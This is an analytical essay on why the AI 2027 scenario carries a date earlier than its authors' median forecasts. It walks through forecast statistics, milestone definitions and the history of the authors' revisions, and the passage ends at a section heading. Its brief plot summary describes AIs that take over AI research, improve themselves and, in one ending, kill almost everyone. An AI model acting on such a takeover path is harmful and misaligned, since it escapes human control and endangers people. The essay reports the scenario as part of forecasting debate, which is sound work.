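# Dating an AI scenario earlier than its authors' median forecast

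## What a single-path scenario says about dates

An AI scenario describes how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years, and what might follow from it, as a sequence of events. Some scenarios leave the dates vague, while others give a month or quarter for each event. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a widely read example of the dated kind. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 onwards. At the start, the company's AI agents bungle simple errands. By early 2027 they do nearly all of its programming, and China steals the leading model. During 2027 the AIs take over AI research, improve themselves and become far more capable than any human. In one ending they kill almost everyone in 2030, and in the other the company slows down in time. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and he and several co-authors make up the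 AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI.

These authors thought the year in the title was the single most likely one for superhuman AI to arrive, but they also thought it would probably arrive later. These views are consistent because the most likely year can come before the median, and most of the argument about how to date a scenario depends on this distinction.

A single-path scenario is a dated narrative that follows one course of events from start to finish. *AI 2027* stretches the definition a little because it has two endings, but both share the same early date for the automation of programming, which happens before they split at a vote on whether to slow down.

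A single-path scenario can give an event a specific date even when its authors are very unsure when it will happen. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says its authors are highly uncertain and cannot confidently predict a specific year. A single narrative can't show that uncertainty, because once something happens in March 2027 of the story, the rest is set in a world where rivals have reacted, governments have been briefed, and the next model is already in training. An author who gives March 2027 a one or two per cent chance, and some month in 2031 nearly as much, still has to choose one of them for the story.

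The author could instead write "at some point in the next fifteen years", which is much more likely to be true but defeats most of the purpose of a scenario. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, discussed this tradeoff in *50* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. He argued that people often said some sort of AI takeover could happen without working through what it would look like. A concrete account gives readers something definite to accept or reject, but each added detail makes the whole less likely. For instance, his team made itself name the goals that its fictional AIs end up with, although Lifland recalled giving that answer a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The date in the title is another such detail.

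### A forecast is a spread of dates

A forecast of when something will happen is a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100 percentage points among this year, next year, and each later year, perhaps keeping a few for "never".

A percentile is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a given chance of happening. If the 10th percentile is mid-2026, the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening by mid-2026. The median is the 50th percentile, so the event is as likely to happen by that date as after it. The mode is the peak of the distribution, which in a forecast by calendar year is the "most likely year". The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability.

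On a symmetrical bell curve the mode, median and mean coincide, so forecasters don't need to say which one they are quoting. Forecasts about AI are rarely symmetrical, because an event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today but can easily take decades longer than expected. The distribution therefore tends to rise fairly steeply and end in a long tail of late dates. This right-skewed shape usually puts the mode first, the median after it and the mean last.

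Suppose that in April 2025 someone forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. In this illustration, which is not any author's own forecast, the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 3.5 years and a sigma of 0.8. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so a wait of less than half the median is exactly as likely as a wait of more than twice the median. Sigma measures the spread of the logarithm. With a sigma of 0.8, there is about a two-thirds chance that the wait falls between 1.6 and 7.8 years.

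The three dates follow from standard formulas:

- median = 3.5 years, which falls in late 2028
- mode = median × exp(−sigma²) = 3.5 × exp(−0.64) ≈ 1.85 years, which falls in early 2027
- mean = median × exp(sigma²/2) = 3.5 × exp(0.32) ≈ 4.8 years, which falls in early 2030

So one person with one coherent opinion can give three dates spread over three years. Year by year, the same opinion looks like this (rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly):

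| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 17% | 19% |
| 2027 | 19% | 38% |
| 2028 | 15% | 53% |
| 2029 | 11% | 65% |
| 2030 | 8% | 73% |
| Later | 27% | |

The most likely year is 2027, at about 19%. The chance that AGI has arrived by the end of 2027 is about 38%, which leaves 62% for later. This forecaster can therefore say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that AGI will probably not have arrived by the end of it. The two statements are consistent because 2027 is more likely than any other single year but less likely than all the later years combined.

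The most likely year, 2027, leads 2026 by only two percentage points and 2028 by four, so a small revision to the forecast could change which year is most likely while hardly moving the median. The size of the lead also depends on the unit of time. A month-by-month scenario has to assign events to particular months, and even the most likely month, around February 2027, has a chance of only about 1.6%.

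With a lognormal distribution and a fixed median, more uncertainty about the date makes the most likely date earlier. If the median stays at 3.5 years and the forecaster becomes less sure, raising sigma from 0.8 to 1.2, the mode moves to early 2026. If sigma is lowered to 0.4 instead, the mode moves to the spring of 2028. A reader who takes "most likely in 2027" as a confident claim may therefore be mistaking uncertainty for confidence.

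The mean is the least useful of the three here because a few very late dates can make it much later, and any chance of "never" leaves it without a finite value. The AI Futures Project's own comparison of its forecasts uses modes and medians.

Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this illustration. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Lifland's 10th percentile for the full automation of coding was mid-2027, his median was mid-2032 and his 90th percentile was 2085. His median was five years after his 10th percentile and more than fifty years before his 90th. A lognormal distribution starting at the end of 2025 and fitted to his first two figures would have its 90th percentile in about 2054, roughly 30 years earlier than his.

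Those percentiles were what the group calls an all-things-considered forecast, meaning the forecaster's final probabilities after adjusting a model's output. Lifland's model, run with his own settings, had given a median of late 2030. He added about a year and a half, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found and because it left out possible shortages of training data. Another number in circulation comes from setting every input of the model to its median value and running it once. AI Futures Project warns that this result can differ significantly from the median of many runs with varied inputs. Readers might see any of these numbers presented as "the forecast".

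Most such forecasts are also conditional. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside *AI 2027*, assumes no pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Anyone who thinks such events are reasonably likely should expect later dates than the published ones, even if they agree with the rest of the model.

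### The arrival of what?

The example so far has involved a single event. When the AXRP interviewer asked why superhuman AI should come in 2027, Lifland first wanted to know which kind he meant, because "the answer changes depending on what milestone you're talking about". His group tracks several milestones, each roughly a step beyond the last.

The first milestone is the automation of coding. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic called this the superhuman coder. A company reaches it when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The group later switched to the Automated Coder (AC). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes this as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off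 all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The two milestones are similar, but the AC sets no figure for the speed or number of agents, so a date for one doesn't exactly apply to the other.

Besides coding, AI research requires choosing what to investigate, picking experiments and learning from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. An AI that also has this skill is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the threshold roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human researchers in the world working without AI.

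Both of these milestones concern work inside an AI company. The next, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. This is what AI Futures Project means when it gives a date for AGI. The last and highest milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI). The group defines it as an AI for which, at virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between it and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

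Each of these milestones has its own distribution, with its own mode and median. In April 2025 Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Those medians are only a year apart, but the time between milestones is very uncertain. In December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. A reader who mistakes a date for automated coding for the date of superintelligence could be wrong by a few months or by many years.

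Forecasting the first milestone and then adding a fixed delay for each of the others does not work, for two reasons. First, with skewed distributions, the median of a total is generally not the sum of the medians. Second, the waits between milestones are correlated. On AXRP, Lifland explained that if coding is automated within a year, that is evidence that AI progress needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, so the later steps should need less as well. In futures where the first milestone comes early, then, the rest tend to follow quickly. An author who sets the automation of coding at an early date therefore has some reason to make the later steps fast too.

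Whether a forecaster expects "superhuman AI in 2027" can depend on which milestone the phrase refers to, as the group's November 2026 forecasts show. Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. A forecaster at the lower end of that range thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will probably have taken over AI research but will probably not yet match top experts at nearly everything else.

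Outside the group, people use terms even more loosely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained in the same month that people who quote timelines are often talking about different things. They may mean the time until a system has certain abilities, the time until it changes the physical world, the point of no return after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, or the death of everyone. He thought all of these were worth forecasting. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. This is a real but small disagreement with the AI Futures Project, and we can tell it is small only because both sides had named the same milestone.

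Naming the milestone makes a date meaningful, but the author still has to choose the date. A forecast for TED-AI, for example, is a distribution over possible dates, and a story can use only one of them. The author could choose the most likely year or the median, which is a year or more later. An even earlier date than these also makes sense if the purpose is to prepare people for the case that would leave them the least time.

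## How AI 2027 and other scenarios came to be dated early

Kokotajlo and his co-authors dated AI 2027 by his median forecast, but his median moved to a later date while they were writing. As a result, the story was set earlier than his median, which they had not intended.

According to AI Futures Project, work on the first draft began in January 2024. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2027, where it had been since late 2022. His 2018 forecasts had implied a median of roughly 2070, and by the summer of 2021 his median was about 2029. Lifland's median in January 2024 was 2038. Splitting the difference between the two would have put the story in the early 2030s.

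Lifland later explained that the team wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than designing a story by committee. The other authors found 2027 plausible enough to help. Lifland has since said that pushing for a date between their views would probably have been reasonable, but that he didn't really consider it.

Kokotajlo, after comparing memories with Lifland, recalled that the team wrote AI 2027 and its supporting research in parallel over many months. The story used some of the research directly, such as the estimates of how much computing power each company would have. The 2027 date, however, came from Kokotajlo's own view of how much companies would gain by scaling up the training of AI agents, together with a very rough early version of the timelines model. The team used the finished model, published with the story, mostly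 to check that the date was still plausible.

Lifland and Jurkovic's finished model uses a method known as "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AIs will max out a set of tests in AI research engineering, then adds time for the ways real work is harder than the tests. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo said this argument was the main reason he had moved his median to 2028. He suspected he found it convincing because of earlier events, such as disappointing returns from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text.

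By then the draft was nearly final. The team considered setting the story about a year later but decided against it. Kokotajlo explained that the rewrite would have taken a lot of time and would not really have changed the story's implications. He added that they would have done it if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Changing the dates alone would not have been enough, because every company in the story would have had another year's worth of chips.

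The date in *AI 2027* began as a median forecast but was no longer the median by publication. It was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and the authors have defended it on that basis.

The team chose the title of AI 2027 separately, using a survey. Kokotajlo originally favoured "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like", but his colleagues persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". The candidate without a year, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", still had a proposed web address ending in 2027.

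Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for AGI was 2028, gave it a little less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland, whose median was 2031, put the chance at 20–25%. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on ai 2027* concluded that nobody associated with the project, except perhaps Jurkovic, expected things to go as fast as in the story.

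The authors don't appear to have picked a remote possibility to get attention. When someone suggested that they privately gave 2027 about a 10% chance and wanted to make people think about it, Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. The history of his medians supports this. Lifland gave some weight to warning people that things could get strange very soon, though he wasn't sure it had affected his decision.

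### How the medians moved after publication

Both men's medians moved further from 2027 after April 2025, then back toward it during 2026. The table combines the forecast history that AI Futures Project published in January 2026 with the group's three later updates.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | | 2033 |
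| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI (as TED-AI) | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI (as TED-AI) | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
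| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April 2026 dates for TED-AI are approximate, because Kokotajlo and colleagues said only that these medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. In November 2026, the group gave a 35–65% probability that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, rather than medians.

Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable, and even those do not always rest on the same assumptions. In August 2026, AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. The group admitted that its earlier documents had implied an allowance for such slowdowns, while some authors were explicitly assuming there would be none. Some of the change in the forecasts between April and August could therefore come from settling on one assumption.

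Lifland began forecasting later dates in July 2025, when he corrected errors in the timelines model and took account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In December, AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. The group attributed much of this difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

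The group first moved its forecasts back towards 2027 in April 2026, after AI progress in coding was faster than it had expected. The main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo and colleagues had thought that this length was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half.

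Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months. That part of the change came from his judgement about what full automation requires, which METR's measurements could not have settled.

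In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added methods that did not rely on time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their preferred method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving May 2028. The group's full model also accounts for AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, and Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027.

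A second new method extrapolated the revenue of AI companies and gave similar dates to the other two. Kokotajlo said this agreement made him slightly more confident. I would not put much weight on it, and the group itself warned that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the inputs. The evidence on uplift was also very loose. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own coding uplift at about 4, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

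### Behind the scenario's schedule, then ahead of it

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, overall, progress was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario's numerical predictions.

OpenAI's valuation shows how this kind of score works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. Two months of predicted progress took about six months, so the actual pace was about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that AI scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%.

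The total depends on how one averages predictions of such different kinds. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures. A post on the blog Second Thoughts criticised the 65% figure for mostly reflecting things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group itself estimated uplift, which is closer to what AI can do in real work, at only 17% of the predicted level. Part of that shortfall came from the group lowering its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

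By July 2026 the overall figure was about 75%, and in August AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which metrics were used and how they were averaged. It calculated that at a steady 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some parts of the plot matched events less well. For example, the story has China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

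On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that AI's acceleration of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Their main source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

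Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. The scenario doesn't reach that level until about the spring of 2027, which explains the five months.

A 75% pace and a five-month lead can both be right, because the first describes how far a mixed collection of measures has moved since April 2025, and the second describes how much AI is speeding up progress at one company now. They are harder to reconcile on AI's contribution to research, which was among the scenario's worst misses in February, while a closely related quantity was ahead of the scenario by November. Either that contribution grew very fast during 2026 or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. One of the group's November calculations assumes fast growth, from a 1.2-fold speedup in May to 1.7-fold in November.

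Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the group's existing model had put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. The December 2025 model had moved the dates later partly because it assumed less help from AI before full automation, so METR's finding weakened one of the main reasons for the long shift.

To make new forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations mostly pointed to the second half of 2027, although one based on how much faster employees said they were working gave mid-2028. All the authors settled on 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Filtering a model this way is reasonable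 if METR's estimate is right, but the forecast then depends on futures that were very unusual among the model's simulations. The group offered several explanations for the model's error but said it could not reach strong conclusions about them.

METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. If 1.4 were the right figure and AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3 times, and the five-month lead would shrink or disappear. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress during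 the baseline period may have been unusually slow. METR acknowledged that it could also be underestimating future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that employees using the company's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal poll answers as very weak evidence.

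The writer Ramez Naam reads the evidence differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario projected. This doesn't refute METR's finding, because Naam uses little data from Anthropic and measures the length of messy tasks, not the rate of improvement on tidy ones. But it does bear on how much the tidy tasks reveal, which is the weakness METR identified in its own index.

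Others thought METR's report should have changed fewer minds. Zvi thought many people should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace.

The November forecasts make 2027 look like a better date than it did for most of the period since publication, but they don't predict that the story will happen on time. *AI 2027* goes from automated coding to superintelligence within that year, and the group's probabilities for even TED-AI ranged from below 50% to above it. Forecasts made in November 2026 also can't show whether 2027 was a sensible choice in April 2025, when the authors had none of this evidence.

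### Other scenarios and their dates

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", from August 2021, predates *AI 2027* and tells the story of AI year by year. The year in its title is three years before the 2029 median he held at the time, but this is not an example of early dating, because the story stops before AGI arrives. He had intended to continue to AGI and beyond, and later said that he "chickened out".

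*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, is a clearer case of a path dated earlier than its author expects. The post takes its date from Anthropic's prediction and describes what would have to happen up to 2027 for that prediction to be likely to come true. Its author then explains why he thinks it won't. He gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had included intermediate predictions that people could check along the way. Because the path is used to test someone else's forecast, it is deliberately earlier than the author's own median and needs little defence.

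Joshua Clymer's "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years", published in early 2025, also has a short timescale in its title. Scenarios do not have to be early, however. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has a much later year in its title.

*AI 2027* is unusual among these scenarios because its date was originally the lead author's central estimate and became early only when he revised that estimate. The team kept the date in the spring of 2025 because of the work that rewriting would have taken. That doesn't give readers a reason to prefer a story set in 2027 to one set in 2028, so the authors also needed to argue that the most likely year was a good one to write about.

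## The case for telling the most likely path

Kokotajlo and colleagues described the scenario on its front page as their best guess, and said that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and not recommending anything. They found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, and accepted that being concrete meant showing one future out of many. They compared the exercise to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Working through a course of events reveals questions people had missed, and specific predictions let everyone check years later who was right.

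Kokotajlo was still calling *AI 2027* a best guess on a 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security publication. He contrasted it with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he called a recommendation. An author can set a recommendation in whatever year suits the advice, but must date a best guess according to their own probabilities.

Lifland gave his latest account in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, which came out in August 2026, although he seems to have recorded it before the group's April forecasts. He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to write what they thought most likely on the biggest points, such as timing, whether the AIs end up with goals of their own and how far the government gets involved. They filled in smaller details knowing that each was improbable. He said basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most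 likely year or close to it, but he allowed that one could debate whether "most likely" should mean the mode or the median.

The mode, or most likely year, has some statistical support. It is the best guess if only the exact year counts as right, though the median is better for keeping the average error small. In the illustrative forecast from earlier, with a median wait of 3.5 years, a story set in 2027 has a 19% chance of naming the right year, compared with 15% for one set in 2028. A story that puts AGI at the peak of the curve misses by about 3.2 years on average, compared with about 2.8 for one that puts it at the median. Both differences are small, so an author who cares about accuracy could defend 2028 about as well as 2027.

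### How early is too early?

Lifland gave his most specific defence in a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, under Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, which argues that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates. One commenter could not see why the team had picked 2027 when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The commenter would have chosen 2029 or 2030, and found it a bit disingenuous to pick the most likely year. Lifland replied that using the mode seemed fine to him as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were transparent about it.

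That band holds 70% of the forecaster's probability. Its cut-offs are close to one standard deviation either side of the middle of a bell curve. Lifland did not argue for those exact cut-offs, but the idea is that authors shouldn't set a story so early that they give the event less than about a 15% chance of having happened by then.

The story passed this test in April 2025, when Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at nearly even and Lifland put it at 20–25%. On Lifland's estimate it passed by a smaller margin than it seems to, because his estimate is for AGI and the story reaches superintelligence by December 2027, which he must have thought less likely.

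The test also rules out some modes. In a lognormal forecast, the percentile at which the peak falls depends only on sigma, the measure of spread:

- percentile of the mode = Φ(−sigma), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x

The mode is at the 34th percentile with a sigma of 0.4, the 21st with 0.8, as in the illustration, and the 12th with 1.2. It falls below Lifland's band once sigma passes about 1.04. An author this uncertain about the date should not set the most likely path at its most likely date, even with a clear label, because the author thinks the event will almost certainly come later.

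Lifland's own forecast later got close to this limit. A lognormal fitted to the 10th percentile and median he gave in December 2025 for automated coding has a sigma of about 1.14, which puts its peak at roughly the 13th percentile. The fit is crude, since his real forecast had a much longer tail. But even without the fit, the story's date had become too early for him, because *AI 2027* puts automated coding in early 2027 and his 10th percentile was mid-2027. If the team had first published the same story that December, it would have failed his test on his own forecast.

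It might still have passed on Kokotajlo's percentiles. Lifland told AXRP that he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. So the answer can depend on the date, the milestone and whose percentiles we use.

The second half of the test is transparency. In a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo pointed to the scenario's first footnote. There the authors told readers that their median was somewhat later than the dates in the story, which showed "something like our mode". Writing from memory, he conceded that the footnote did not give his own median of 2028. The authors disclosed the gap, but they put the early date in the title and explained it in a footnote that gave no number for the median.

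### Why follow one author?

The team's decision to follow Kokotajlo's view has a better rationale than seniority, which is that a story has to show the reasons behind a forecast playing out. Lifland told AXRP what Kokotajlo's reasons were in early 2024. AIs already seemed very good at most things except long tasks, where they had to notice their own mistakes and change approach. Companies had done little training aimed at that weakness, so a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough to fix it. And if trends continued, AIs would max out every benchmark Kokotajlo knew of by about the end of 2027.

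A story set in 2027 follows fairly naturally from those beliefs. Lifland's median at the time was well into the 2030s. To set the story between the two dates, the authors would have needed an obstacle that delayed AI for several years and was then overcome. Kokotajlo did not expect such an obstacle, and Lifland presumably expected a longer delay, so a compromise could easily have produced a story that nobody on the team believed. Lifland gave a simpler explanation, that one person should have the final say, and added that the authors had few strong disagreements anyway.

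Other forecasters were also closer to Kokotajlo on the most likely year than on the median. Forecasters whose medians differ by years may still agree closely on the mode, because much of their disagreement is about how long the tail of late dates should be. Lifland told AXRP that his median for AGI was about 2035 and Kokotajlo's was 2030, but he thought the most likely year was around 2028 or 2029 for both of them. Forecasts from outside the team also had modes earlier than their medians. In April 2025, the forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, two sites that collect predictions from the public, peaked in or at the very end of 2027 and had medians in 2031. A commenter on *thoughts on ai 2027* had a median in the second half of 2028 and still called the scenario's progression of AI capabilities close to their modal timeline.

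I think the best argument for using the mode is that the story's five authors could all accept 2027 as a likely year. They could not have agreed on a median without someone compromising.

This doesn't quite fit how the team presented the work. The front page carried five names and called the scenario "our best guess", so readers had no particular reason to think that one man's forecast had set the date. Co-author Scott Alexander did tell his own readers that he and others on the team had later medians and expected automation to go more slowly. On Astral Codex Ten, he hoped the scenario would make "our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible". Three to five years from April 2025 is 2028 to 2030, and the story reaches superintelligence before 2028.

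Lifland has since conceded that a date between the authors' views would probably have been reasonable. By the spring of 2025 that would have meant 2029 or 2030, as the commenter had suggested.

### The four-month plan for a six-month project

Linch, another commenter in the thread under Ord's essay, offered a defence that the authors had not given. Suppose you expect a project to take six months. If you wrote it out step by step, your plan might take only four, with the other two months being a buffer for expected and unexpected delays. Someone scheduling other work around the project needs the six-month figure, but a colleague who wants to follow your thinking or find a better way of doing the work may get more from the four-month plan, because they can criticise each step.

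On this reading, *AI 2027* is like the four-month plan. It shows events going roughly as the authors expected, while their median forecasts of 2028 and 2031 allow for delays, though they didn't expect any particular one.

Such delays are hard to include in a story. A forecaster can add a year for "something going wrong" without saying what, but a novelist has to say what happened in that year. If China blockades Taiwan, chips become scarce, but relations between the US and China also change, and so does everything in the plot that depends on them. The rest of the story would then follow from an event that the author thinks probably won't happen, and readers would reasonably spend their time arguing about the blockade. The author could skip ahead a year without explanation, but that would leave a gap in an account meant to show how one thing leads to another.

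Suppose the four-month project faces ten possible setbacks, each with an independent 10% chance of adding two months. The expected delay is 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 months, which gives the six-month estimate.

| What happens | Chance | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
| No setbacks | 35% | 4 months |
| One particular setback and no others | 4% | 6 months |
| Exactly one setback, whichever it is | 39% | 6 months |
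| Two or more setbacks | 26% | 8 months or longer |

(The second row is one of the ten cases that make up the third.)

The smooth plan is easily the most likely single course of events, at 35% against 4% for any plan with one specific setback, so Linch is right that it is a sensible plan to write down. But the most likely length of the project is six months, not four, because there are ten ways to have exactly one setback, and together they are slightly more likely than having none. In this example six months is also the median.

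The analogy therefore gives a good reason to leave unexplained delays out of the story, but the same reasoning implies that the story will finish too soon. The commenter who had raised the objection noticed this, and asked whether 2028 to 2031 wasn't the case where things go roughly as expected, with 2027 the case where AI improvements meet no roadblocks.

Linch's account also differs from the authors' defence. They called 2027 their most likely year after counting possible delays, whereas Linch treated it as the year that results when delays are left out. If Linch's description is the better one, the story's date could be earlier than the authors' mode as well as their medians. It is also unclear whether a path written this way is the most likely one.

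Lifland doesn't claim that the team followed the method strictly. He told AXRP that writing down the most likely thing at each point can make a story too normal. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author working that way will never include it, however many months the story covers. The team tried somewhat to avoid this, and he now thinks they probably should have included more strange events. But he said critics could then call any one of those events far-fetched, and they would probably be right that that exact event wouldn't happen.

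A colleague who receives the four-month project plan usually hears about the six-month estimate too, while readers of a published scenario may see only the earlier date. The analogy therefore supports publishing the smooth path together with the later date, but not putting the earlier date in the title.

### Principle and convenience

The date stayed at 2027 after Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 because of the work involved in changing it, not because of any of these arguments. The authors have openly acknowledged this.

 

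Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the story's figures for computing power fairly easily. But moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or twice as slow, would have meant rewriting a large part of the scenario, he said.

Kokotajlo's other reason was that a year's delay would not really have changed the implications. That is plausible for a move from 2027 to 2028, because the same US president would be in office and the companies and their rivalry with China would probably look much the same. It is less plausible for a move to Lifland's 2031. Ord calculates that a more recent forecast of Kokotajlo's gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term and 35% in the next, and he treats these as very different situations to plan for. In a story set in 2031, a different administration would help decide whether to slow down.

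Even where the argument holds, it shows only that rewriting the scenario wasn't worth the effort. If 2027 and 2028 have the same implications, an author starting a new scenario has no reason to prefer 2027.

This history makes "disingenuous" seem the wrong word for the authors' motives. They chose the date when it was Kokotajlo's median, kept it because changing it would have taken a lot of work, and disclosed the difference. The commenter's follow-up was harder to answer. The commenter argued that how a choice comes across to the public, and what happens if 2027 passes uneventfully, matter more than whether the choice feels fine to the authors. Lifland agreed that they should judge such decisions by their likely effects. But a date well inside his percentile band, even with an accurate footnote, can still give most readers the wrong idea.

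The authors do not seem to have made a rule of dating scenarios at the mode of their forecasts. After publication, Kokotajlo said the group was working on another large scenario, "AI 2032", and that its date would represent Lifland's median.

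## The case for a later date and the case for a deliberately early one

Some critics of *AI 2027* had wanted something close to what the team planned for "AI 2032", a story set at an author's median. They were concerned more with the date's effect on readers than with statistics. A scenario's date affects how urgently people take it before that year arrives and how much they trust its authors afterwards. The critics thought a later date would do better overall. Others apply the same standard and conclude that authors should deliberately describe an early path.

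### Setting the story at the median or later

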